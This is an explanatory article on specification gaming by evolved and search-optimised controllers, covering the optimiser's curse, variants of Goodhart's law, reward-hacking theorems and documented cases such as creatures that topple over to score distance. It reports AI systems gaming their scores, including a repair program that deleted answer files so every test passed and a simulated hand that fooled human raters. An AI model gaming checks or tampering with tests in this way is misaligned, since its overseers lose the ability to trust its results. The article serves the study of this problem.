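# Specification gaming by evolutionary and search-based optimisation of controllers

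## What is an evolved controller, and when does it game its score?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions. In a walking robot, it is the program that reads the joint angles and sets the motor torques. In a computer that plays video games, it is the neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a joystick move, and people who work on games usually call it a policy. Engineers mostly write controllers by hand, starting from a model of the machine. Since the 1970s they have also been able to use evolutionary algorithms, in which a computer makes random variations of a controller, tries each one, keeps whatever scores highest and repeats the process from there. A controller produced this way is called an evolved controller.

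Practitioners keep finding controllers that score very well but do not do the job, because random variation happened upon a flaw in the scoring. Researchers call this specification gaming. In a laboratory it wastes an afternoon, but in a controller meant for a car or an aircraft it would be a hazard that does not show up in the test results.

### A legged robot scored by distance

In the introductory example of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), someone wants a legged robot to walk. They measure how far the robot walks before it falls, and breed from the controllers that got farthest. The distance is the score, the number that the search is designed to maximise, and the rule that computes it is the fitness function.

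Lehman (2019) explains in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that trials on a physical robot are slow and expensive and can damage the robot or anything near it. Few people therefore run the whole search on a physical robot, and the trials usually take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the body and the ground would move under the controller's commands. Test code starts each trial, determines when the robot has fallen, reads its position and records the result. The fitness function, the simulator and the test code together make up the evaluator, everything used to compute a candidate controller's score.

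Distance is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Presumably the designer wants a robot that stays upright, does not wreck its motors and walks just as well outside the simulator, but none of that is in the formula. Lehman gives an example of the same problem outside robotics, an evolved credit-scoring model in which accuracy on past data stands in for lending that is efficient, legal and fair.

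### One generation, step by step

The simplest evolutionary algorithm to follow is the evolution strategy. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, took a very plain version from the 1970s and trained neural networks to play Atari games with it. Their networks had about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix what a network does. One generation went like this:

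1. Take the current parameters, $\theta_t$. Make 798 copies, and add a small random number to every parameter of every copy. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so copy $i$ has the parameters $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$.
2. Let each copy play one game from start to finish, and record its score. For the robot, this would be one walk, up to the fall.
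3. Sort the copies by score and discard all but the best 50.
4. Average those 50, with more weight on the better ones, to get the parameters for the next generation:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j \epsilon_j, \qquad w_j \propto \log(50.5) - \log(j)$$

Here $j$ is a copy's rank. The weights add up to 1, with about 8% for the best copy and 0.02% for the fiftieth. Then the loop starts again. Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors, long enough for at most a few thousand generations.

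The score reduces a whole game or walk to one number, and the optimiser uses that number only to rank candidates. Two robots that both cover ten metres therefore rank equally, even if one strides and the other tumbles. Luck also affects the ranking, because each copy gets a single trial. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that their finished networks often scored very differently from one starting condition to the next, and that training tended to stay for long stretches at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves.

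A year earlier Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, had used a variant that throws no copy away. It moves the parameters toward every perturbation in proportion to the score that the perturbation earned:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \epsilon_i$$

where $F_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $n$ the number of copies and $\alpha$ the step size. (In practice they replaced the raw scores by ranks, so that one freak result could not dominate.) The sum is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the average score of the whole cloud of copies rises fastest. The two variants came out about even on Atari. After the full training time the plain one did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons between runs and significantly worse in 7.

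The method is also easy to spread over many machines, because each worker has to report only a score. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core computer, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Some of the trained humanoids walked sideways or backwards.

### Relatives and rivals

Other evolutionary algorithms change different parts of this loop. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of distinct parents instead of one averaged candidate, and makes children by mutating parents and often by mixing two of them. Genetic programming evolves program code rather than a list of numbers. Neuroevolution is any of these methods applied to neural networks, so the Atari experiments above are neuroevolution too. CMA-ES, the best-known evolution strategy, also adapts the shape of its random noise, and works best with small or moderate numbers of parameters.

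Gradient-based reinforcement learning, the more common way to train a network to act, also maximises a score, but it varies the actions rather than the parameters at random. A policy-gradient method has one network choose its actions partly by chance, then uses calculus to adjust the parameters so that actions associated with high reward become more likely. An evolution strategy randomly perturbs the parameters and runs each altered copy. Reinforcement learning can therefore use the individual rewards and their timing, whereas evolution uses only the total. Salimans and colleagues showed that, as a result, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps in an episode, while that of an evolution strategy does not depend on it. However, their evolution strategy needed between 3 and 10 times as much play on most Atari games to match a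 standard reinforcement-learning method. *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of the field, reports that the evolution strategy CMA-ES coped better with noise, poor starting points and badly chosen settings than one gradient-based method, which could learn faster from a good start.

Evolution needs no derivatives, which is its most important property for understanding gaming. The evaluator can contain collision rules, if-statements, text files or a commercial game, as long as it outputs a number. This flexibility is a large part of evolution's appeal, but it also means that designers can, and do, put code into the evaluator that nobody wrote with an optimiser in mind.

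### When a high score counts as gaming

The usual definition of specification gaming, from the DeepMind post *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." A robot meant to walk games its score if it scores well without walking properly, but not if it falls over at once and scores badly, or if it scores well by walking properly. An exploit is the particular behaviour that earns the high score when a robot is gaming.

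In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without stacking.

Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". Lehman distinguishes it from negative side effects, where the machine reaches the goal but causes damage that the fitness function left out. An office robot that knocks over a vase while cleaning the floor has caused a side effect. The robot is reward hacking if it earns a point for each mess it cleans up and makes new messes to earn more points.

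The definition is hard to apply because half of it refers to something that exists only in the designer's head. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, and it surprised expert players and proved pivotal. Both were unexpected ways to satisfy an objective. People admire Move 37 and treat the flipped block as a fault to repair, but Krakovna and colleagues concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." The flipped block is even a good sign to someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm is good at maximising a given number.

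The same behaviour can be a legitimate solution for one purpose and an exploit for another. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a stock of different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking after damage to its legs. They searched for the fastest gait at every possible amount of foot contact, including none, which they assumed was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this as a legitimate solution, and it is one for that purpose, because a robot with six damaged feet could use it. If the robot had to carry a camera on its back, the same gait would be an exploit, even with the same controller, simulator and score. Similarly, Salimans and colleagues counted the odd gaits of their humanoids, such as walking sideways, in favour of their method, as a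 sign of wide exploration, but a customer who had ordered a walking robot might not accept one that walks sideways.

So nobody can identify specification gaming from the score and a video alone, without also knowing what the score was for. In practice, the best evidence is probably how the designer responds. If they watch the behaviour and then rewrite the evaluator, they evidently wanted something else. In the usual course of events Lehman describes, an intuitive fitness function leads to a result that makes sense only in hindsight, the experimenter patches the function, and sometimes another exploit appears and needs another patch. This test is rough, since people also discover what they want by seeing what they get, but it covers most of the documented cases.

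It is unsettled whether evolution is more or less prone to gaming than reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters using an evolution strategy with only 30 copies per generation. When they trained models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to hack the reward unless they added a further penalty, but the evolution strategy did not. They attribute this to the evolution strategy optimising a whole distribution of solutions rather than a single one. That seems plausible for an exploit that depends on exact parameter values, because most of the perturbed copies would miss it and the average score would stay low. However, optimising a distribution offers no protection against an exploit that nearly all the neighbouring copies share. The plain evolution strategy of Chrabaszcz and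 colleagues also found and used bugs in an Atari game, so any resistance is at best partial.

### Three places for a flaw

An exploit can arise from a flaw in the measure, the simulator or the test code, and each kind of flaw needs a different repair.

When the measure is flawed, the fitness function rewards the wrong thing even if every calculation is correct. This happened with the Lego block and with the simulated creatures that earned a high ground speed by growing tall and toppling over. The physics was correct, since a tall body does move fast as it falls. The fix is a better formula, but that is hard to write. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description of a stacked block would also require its top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one. If a condition is missing, an easier solution may satisfy the formula. Replacing the formula with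 human judgement does not remove the difficulty, because people can be misled. In one of their examples, a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

A controller can game a sensible measure if the simulator is faulty. Some simulated creatures slid along the ground because their feet sank into the floor between two time steps and the physics engine pushed them out again. They covered the distance the designer had asked for, but they could not have done so this way on a real floor. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant outside the laboratory, even though reality has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a false assumption about how the world works. Designers make such assumptions about real systems too, for instance when they assume that the software that routes a city's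 traffic has no security holes. The "specification" in their sense therefore includes the training environment as well as the reward formula.

Finally, people think least about the test code. A search for program repairs once produced a program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which the test gave full marks to every candidate. The flaw was that candidates had access to those files, which neither better physics nor a better definition of a correct answer would have fixed. The closest category in Krakovna and colleagues' account is reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the stored representation of its own objective. They note that designers tend to assume this cannot happen. That assumption is reasonable for an agent in a sealed simulation but wrong for one that acts in the real world, where the reward function is a file on some computer.

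The boundaries are not sharp. If an aircraft-braking simulation returns zero force because a number was too large to store, one could attribute the error to either the physics model or the code that implements it. The division is still useful as a checklist.

### What the collected cases can show

Most of what we know about gaming by evolved controllers comes from anecdotes. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of gaming from across machine learning, using earlier lists and contributions from other researchers. For evolution, the main source is a collection published in the journal *Artificial Life*, *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020). Its organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received more than 90 submissions and selected a "greatest hits" collection of 27 anecdotes from the work of over 50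 researchers.

The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four categories. "Selection gone wild" covers cases where the fitness function did not match the experimenter's intention. "Unintended debugging" covers software or hardware bugs that evolution revealed. "Exceeded expectations" covers good solutions that nobody had thought of, such as the elbow gait, and "convergence with biology" covers results that resemble something in nature, such as parasitism among self-copying programs. Exploits fall mainly under the first two categories. The figure of 27 is therefore not a count of specification gaming cases, because it includes other kinds of anecdote and a single anecdote can contain two or three cases.

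The stories were worth collecting because researchers tend to regard a gamed fitness function as their own mistake, fix it before the real experiment begins and leave it out of the paper. Lehman concludes that the field may underestimate how common the problem is. The collection consists of first-hand accounts that its organisers checked, so it is much more reliable than hearsay.

The collection cannot be used to estimate how often gaming occurs, though, because nobody counted the searches that ran without incident. People submitted the cases that had astonished them, and the organisers then chose the best, so a dull exploit that a researcher spotted and fixed in ten minutes had little chance of getting in. Surprise is also self-reported, and the organisers warn that hindsight distorts it. They suggest surveying practitioners next. Selecting for good stories makes gaming look more spectacular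 than it typically is, while fixing exploits without reporting them hides ordinary cases, and the collection does not show which effect is larger.

Some of the paper's claims go further than this evidence. The abstract suggests that evolutionary surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems", but cases chosen because they were surprising cannot establish that. The remark that a gap between intended and actual selection is "likely the most common way" in which evolution surprises its users deserves more weight because it comes from people with long experience, but it is still a judgement. The anecdotes do establish that gaming happens, and that it has happened to competent people in many separate laboratories, with different simulators, since at least 1994. Estimating how often it happens requires experiments that report every run, and those are small. Chrabaszcz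 and colleagues, for example, ran each method three times on each of eight games.

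## Why does maximising a score find the flaws in it?

The anecdotes establish that searches exploit flaws, but they do not explain why it happens to careful people. A short calculation helps. Write the score of a candidate controller as

$$S = V + E$$

where $V$ is the controller's true value to the designer and $E$ is the error, the amount by which the evaluator overstates or understates that value. The error includes luck in a single trial as well as any flaw in the measure, the simulator or the test code. Since the search ranks candidates by $S$ alone, a point that comes from a bug counts exactly as much as a point that comes from better walking.

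### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose that $V$ and $E$ vary independently from one candidate to the next, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. For quantities like these, the best prediction of $V$ from $S$ is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of $V$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Since $E$ is independent of $V$, the covariance is just $\sigma_V^2$, and the variance of $S$ is $\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2$. The average true value of candidates with score $s$ is therefore

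$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

If both variances equal 1, the fraction is one half. This also follows by symmetry, since $V$ and $E$ are interchangeable in the sum and each must contribute half of it on average.

Suppose a search now tries 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and the largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The winner therefore scores about 4.6 on average, of which about 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. The evaluator is still unbiased, because the errors of the whole batch average zero. The winner's score is biased only because the search selected it for being the highest.

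| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this model, more search always helps. The winner is a good controller, but its true value is only half its score, and the search usually passes over the best candidate because another had a more favourable error. Improving the evaluator can help more than searching longer. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.7. Halving the standard deviation of the error with 1,000 candidates raises it from 2.3 to 2.9.

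The calculation is the same whatever causes the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. If $E$ is luck, rerunning the winner on fresh trials exposes it, because the score falls from 4.6 to about 2.3 on average. If $E$ comes from a missing term or a physics bug, every rerun gives 4.6 again, because repeating a test removes only the errors that change between repetitions.

### The optimiser's curse

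Decision analysts know the same effect from choosing between investments or projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example (reproduced on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page), three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than estimated on average.

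The effect shrinks when the options differ substantially, because a clearly superior option can win without luck. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction that their simulation model contained an error. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and with two standard deviations it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. The curse is worst when true values are close together, as they are late in an evolutionary run, when most candidates are slight variations on the same parent.

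The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, as the formula above does. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and another paper a year later both did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the amount of shrinkage from the whole set of options. If every candidate has the same error variance, though, all the scores shrink by the same factor, so the same candidate wins and only the designer's expectation of it changes.

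The best correction also depends on how much the options differ. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments, some based on data from an online testing platform. Taking the winner's estimate at face value worked best when the options differed a lot. When they were similar, it was better to use cross-fitting, which uses separate data to select the winner and to measure it.

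### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. People now use the name "Goodhart's law" for almost any problem with targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

Their regressional variant is the case calculated above. The proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. They consider this variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

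In the extremal variant, the search reaches conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range. The aircraft-braking simulation that returned zero force for very large numbers is another example, since its arithmetic worked for ordinary forces. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. Bayesian shrinkage handles the regressional variant fairly well, but the extremal variant involves a sudden change that is hard to predict from ordinary data.

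Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure without changing the thing it used to indicate. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades does not change what they have learned. The evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers is another example, because it raised its score by interfering with the test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, gives a milder example. If informative answers are both longer and better, the score may come to reward length, and optimising it then produces long answers that are no better.

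The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals, such as the people in the (possibly invented) colonial story who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. It poorly describes an evolved gait controller, which has no goals concerning its score. Words like "cheating" suggest an opponent, but the other three mechanisms need only variation and selection.

### How a rare flaw becomes a likely find

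So far every candidate has carried some error. Many exploits are different: almost no candidate triggers them, and the few that do gain a great deal. Let $p$ be the chance that one randomly generated candidate triggers a particular flaw. The chance that none of $n$ independent candidates does so is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a flaw, an engineer who tries 100 controllers by hand has about a 1% chance of finding it and will reasonably conclude that the evaluator works. The chance rises to 63% after 10,000 candidates and to more than 99.99% after 100,000. The plain evolution strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran on Atari games tries 798 candidates per generation, so it would pass 10,000 in its 13th generation and 100,000 in its 126th, early in a run that can last thousands of generations. Even a flaw that one candidate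 in a million triggers would have a 55% chance of turning up within 1,000 generations.

Evaluators also tend to have more than one flaw, and the designer has to fix all of them because the search can exploit any that remain. If there are ten separate flaws, and each candidate has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting any given one, then 1,000 candidates have a 63% chance of hitting at least one.

Selection can spread an exploit from a single candidate to the whole population. Imagine a genetic algorithm with 1,000 candidates that keeps the best 50 and gives each of them 20 children. If one candidate finds an exploit worth more than any legitimate improvement, it ranks first and has 20 children. If half of them inherit the exploit, 10 candidates have it in the next generation and 100 in the one after that. These candidates then fill all 50 parent places, and controllers without the exploit have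 no more descendants. The exploit spreads as long as each parent that carries it passes it to more than one child on average, which here means more than 5% of its children. Later mutations then refine the exploit, just as they would have refined a good gait.

An averaging method such as the plain evolution strategy is somewhat slower to adopt an exploit, because it moves only a small part of the way towards its top copy. A narrow exploit can be lost at this step, while a broad one keeps appearing among the best 50 copies and shifts the average towards it.

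### When more search stops helping

In the table above, true value kept rising with the number of candidates. Whether this happens in practice depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error follows a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, an error above 6 is about 290 times rarer than an error above 5. If it follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but heavy-tailed, an error above 6 is only about 1.7 times rarer.

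Two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describe what happens when a search accepts only candidates that score above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. The paper is mainly about language models trained on human ratings, but these theorems apply to selection in general. Both assume that $V$ and $E$ are independent.

- If the error has a sufficiently light tail, meaning that the ratio of $P(E > t+1)$ to $P(E > t)$ goes to zero, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the accepted candidates grows without bound.
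- If the error has a heavy tail (of a slightly stricter type called subexponential) and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to that of an unselected candidate. All the selection has gone into error.

The reason is that a very high total most likely arose in the least improbable way. With light tails, that is a moderately large $V$ combined with a moderately large error. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is more probable, and $V$ is then about what it would have been without selecting for a high total.

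Past a certain point, candidates with higher scores can have lower true values on average. Suppose the true value $V$ is standard normal and the error $E$ follows the t-distribution above. Candidates that score between 3 and 4 have an average true value of about 1, but the average is only 0.4 for those that score 10 and 0.2 for those that score 20. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves more generally that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

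When controllers are evaluated, random noise between trials is probably light-tailed in many tasks. Errors from bugs can be heavy-tailed, because the number of points gained from a bug need not depend on the controller's skill. Lehman and colleagues report that one bug in the Atari game Q\*bert raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million.

Independence is the weaker assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that practice violates it. They give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Let $V$ be standard normal. Candidates with $V$ between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive no error. A score above 5 could then come from an extraordinary candidate with a correct score or from a mediocre one with a large error, and the mediocre ones are more than 10,000 times as common.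 However high the threshold goes, the accepted candidates are nearly all mediocre. (The paper gives the limit of their average true value as 0. It should be 1, because a candidate at the top of the mediocre range needs slightly less error, but the conclusion is the same: true value stops rising.)

Controllers seem closer to this counterexample than to the theorems. The vibrating creatures drifted along the ground instead of walking, so a high $E$ came with a low $V$. Exploits often have this form, and when they do, a light tail gives no protection. Kwa and colleagues suspect something similar in language models. The two learned scores they examined looked mostly light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that optimising such scores too far made the answers worse.

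Capping the score bounds its error, so the error cannot have a heavy tail, but capping also discards information when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where clipping the reward would remove the incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Replacing raw scores with ranks avoids having to choose a cap, but an abnormally high score still ranks first.

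### Is there a proxy that no search can game?

A designer might hope to avoid all this with a simplified score that is crude but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a score exists. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

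where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms can raise it while lowering the number of clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy can therefore leave out some of what the owner wants without harm, as long as the omitted part never outweighs the part it rewards.

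This tolerance disappears when the robot may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case.) A useful, unhackable proxy would therefore have to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

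The proof is easiest to follow for policies with memory. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy A is the best under both, and some policy B is the worst under both. A weighted coin tossed at the start of each trial can decide between A and B. For any third policy C, some weighting of the coin earns exactly as much as C under the first reward, and some weighting does so under the second. If the two weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them scores higher than C under one reward and lower than C under the other, which makes the pair hackable. The weightings must therefore agree for every C, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. A longer geometric argument covers policies without memory. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not avoid the result, because the theorem applies to any set that contains a small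 solid region of policy space.

I would not read this as proof that every search will game its score, and Skalse and colleagues do not claim that. They call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable even if the only pair of policies it ranks wrongly includes one that no search would reach, or differs too little in true reward to notice. It also counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a complicated but very valuable behaviour that the system is unlikely to learn. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

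For finite sets of policies, however, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This technically covers neural networks run on a computer, since their parameters can take only finitely many values, but it does not guarantee that the designer's own proxy is unhackable. The definition is more useful for very small sets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two policies, the optimised one and a trusted reference, and obtains a proxy that is unhackable between them. Finding out how often reward hacking occurs in practice requires experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite one by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

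### Evolution does not draw candidates at random

A fair objection to the rare-flaw calculation is that it treats candidates as independent draws with a fixed chance $p$, whereas evolution makes each candidate by altering an earlier survivor. Manheim and Garrabrant base their simple models on a plain cut-off, and mention in a footnote that evolutionary selection is an important case that works differently.

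The objection is correct, and the formula can err in either direction. It overstates the danger when a flaw lies far from the current population and no intermediate step raises the score, because $p$ then stays practically zero and a million more candidates may not find the flaw. If partial versions of the exploit already raise the score, the formula understates the danger. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with a chance of one in 1,000. Independent draws need about a million candidates to produce both at once. If the first change alone raises the score, selection keeps it and spreads it, and the second change then takes only about another thousand candidates. Toppling over can evolve gradually in this way, because a slightly taller creature already falls slightly faster.

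Which behaviour a search finds therefore depends on how accessible it is, meaning how much of the space around the current candidates produces it and whether the steps towards it raise the score. Exploits are often accessible in this sense. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the behaviour the designer wanted. For example, a tall body can fall over without any of the extensive coordination between limbs that walking needs.

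But good solutions can also be easy for a search to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots with two wheels and two light sensors that had to reach a lamp. The textbook design, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, connects each sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in eccentric loops that drifted towards the lamp. Watson and Ficici found that spinning filled an extremely large part of the genetic space, the set of all possible connection weights. The textbook solution, which depended on a delicate balance between slight left and right turns, filled a tiny part.

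Spinning was the sturdier solution, although its inelegance makes it look like an exploit. It still worked at high motor speeds, at which the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough, and it tolerated differences between individual robots better and got stuck in corners less often. A simulator bug could not have been responsible, because Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, ran the evolution on eight physical robots, which passed controller settings to one another while they drove around on an electrified floor. The evolved controllers outperformed a hand-designed one. A designer who had taken the spinning for a fault and penalised it would have ended up with a worse controller.

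## How have evolved controllers exploited fitness functions and simulators?

Watson and Ficici's spinning robots looked faulty but worked well. In most of the documented cases from simulated creatures and robot control, the behaviour earned excellent scores but proved useless when someone watched it.

Most of the details below come from accounts that Lehman and colleagues collected, in some cases two decades after the event. Some of these surprises had already appeared in print, but most had not, so many of the details probably rest on recollection. Stories retold at conferences for that long may also have lost complicating details. Karl Sims's famous creatures are also documented in material from the time.

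### Distance without walking or swimming

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed block-shaped animals that a computer had bred for swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and competing for a cube. The search varied their bodies as well as their controllers. A typical population had 300 creatures, and a fifth of them survived each generation.

To evolve walking, Sims at first scored each creature by its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or move like snakes. Instead, they became tall and rigid, and covered ground by falling over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

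A little arithmetic shows why height paid so well. When a uniform pole of height $L$ topples without slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by $L/2$. Averaged over a trial of $T$ seconds, that is a speed of

$$\bar v = \frac{L}{2T}$$

A ten-metre pole in a ten-second trial therefore scores half a metre per second without moving a joint, and a taller pole scores higher. A longer trial would have lowered the score for falling but not for steady walking, since a steady walker's average speed does not depend on $T$. However, it would also have made every evaluation slower.

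Sims instead removed the energy of the fall. Before timing began, he ran the simulation without muscle forces or ground friction until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. Frictionless ground can only push upwards, so a body that starts at rest collapses without gaining sideways speed. After this change the creatures moved by shuffling, crawling like inchworms, hopping and rocking. Sims described the problem and the remedy in 1994, and his video from that year includes outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways. The account of the somersaults comes from the later collection.

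The exploit returned when Sims changed the task to a contest for a cube. Some very tall creatures won by falling on the cube before their opponents could reach it, so Sims made creatures start further back the taller they were.

Five years later Taylor and Massey, two engineers at a physics-software company, rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs and had similar trouble. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, they report that even a reward for moving forwards was surprisingly hard to get right. They first rewarded the distance a creature's centre of mass moved during the trial. In water, this often favoured creatures that pushed hard once at the start and then glided to a halt.

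Here too the length of the trial matters. Drag in their simulated water grew with the square of the speed. Under drag of that kind, a body that starts at speed $v_0$ and then only glides has covered

$$x(T) = \frac{1}{k}\ln(1 + k v_0 T)$$

after $T$ seconds, where $k$ measures the strength of the drag. Suppose $k$ is 1 per metre and the push gives 5 m/s. The glider covers 3.9 m in 10 seconds and 5.5 m in 50. A feeble paddler that keeps up 0.3 m/s covers 3 m and 15 m, so it loses the short trial and wins the long one easily. (The figures are invented, but Taylor and Massey's trials did range from 10 to 50 seconds.) They suspected that longer trials would have helped in some cases. They also point out that no trial is long enough to guarantee that a creature will carry on in the same way once it ends.

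Taylor and Massey tried Sims's remedy for creatures that swam with a single push, giving more weight to speed late in the trial. It helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck on the single push fairly often. In other runs, creatures started the trial folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey also tested alternative fitness measures, including the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least.

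They concluded that a sufficiently careful formula could presumably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but that writing one defeats part of the purpose, which was to state a goal in general terms and let evolution supply the design. Each added clause moves some of the design work back to the person writing the fitness function. Simple measures sometimes worked, though, and their runs produced a good variety of genuine swimmers, many of them snake-like.

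### Two measures of a jump

Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, as he intended. Occasionally, the search instead produced a tall, motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah's second measure was meant to ignore height. If $z_i(t)$ is the height of block $i$ at time $t$, he took the block $k$ that was lowest at the start and scored the creature by

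$$\max_t z_k(t), \qquad k = \arg\min_i z_i(0)$$

The revised fitness function measured how high the block that started lowest rose, so a tower that stayed on the ground now scored nothing. Some creatures then improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks like a head on top of a long thin pole. Each creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over. Because the foot was the block that had started lowest, the creature scored highly without jumping.

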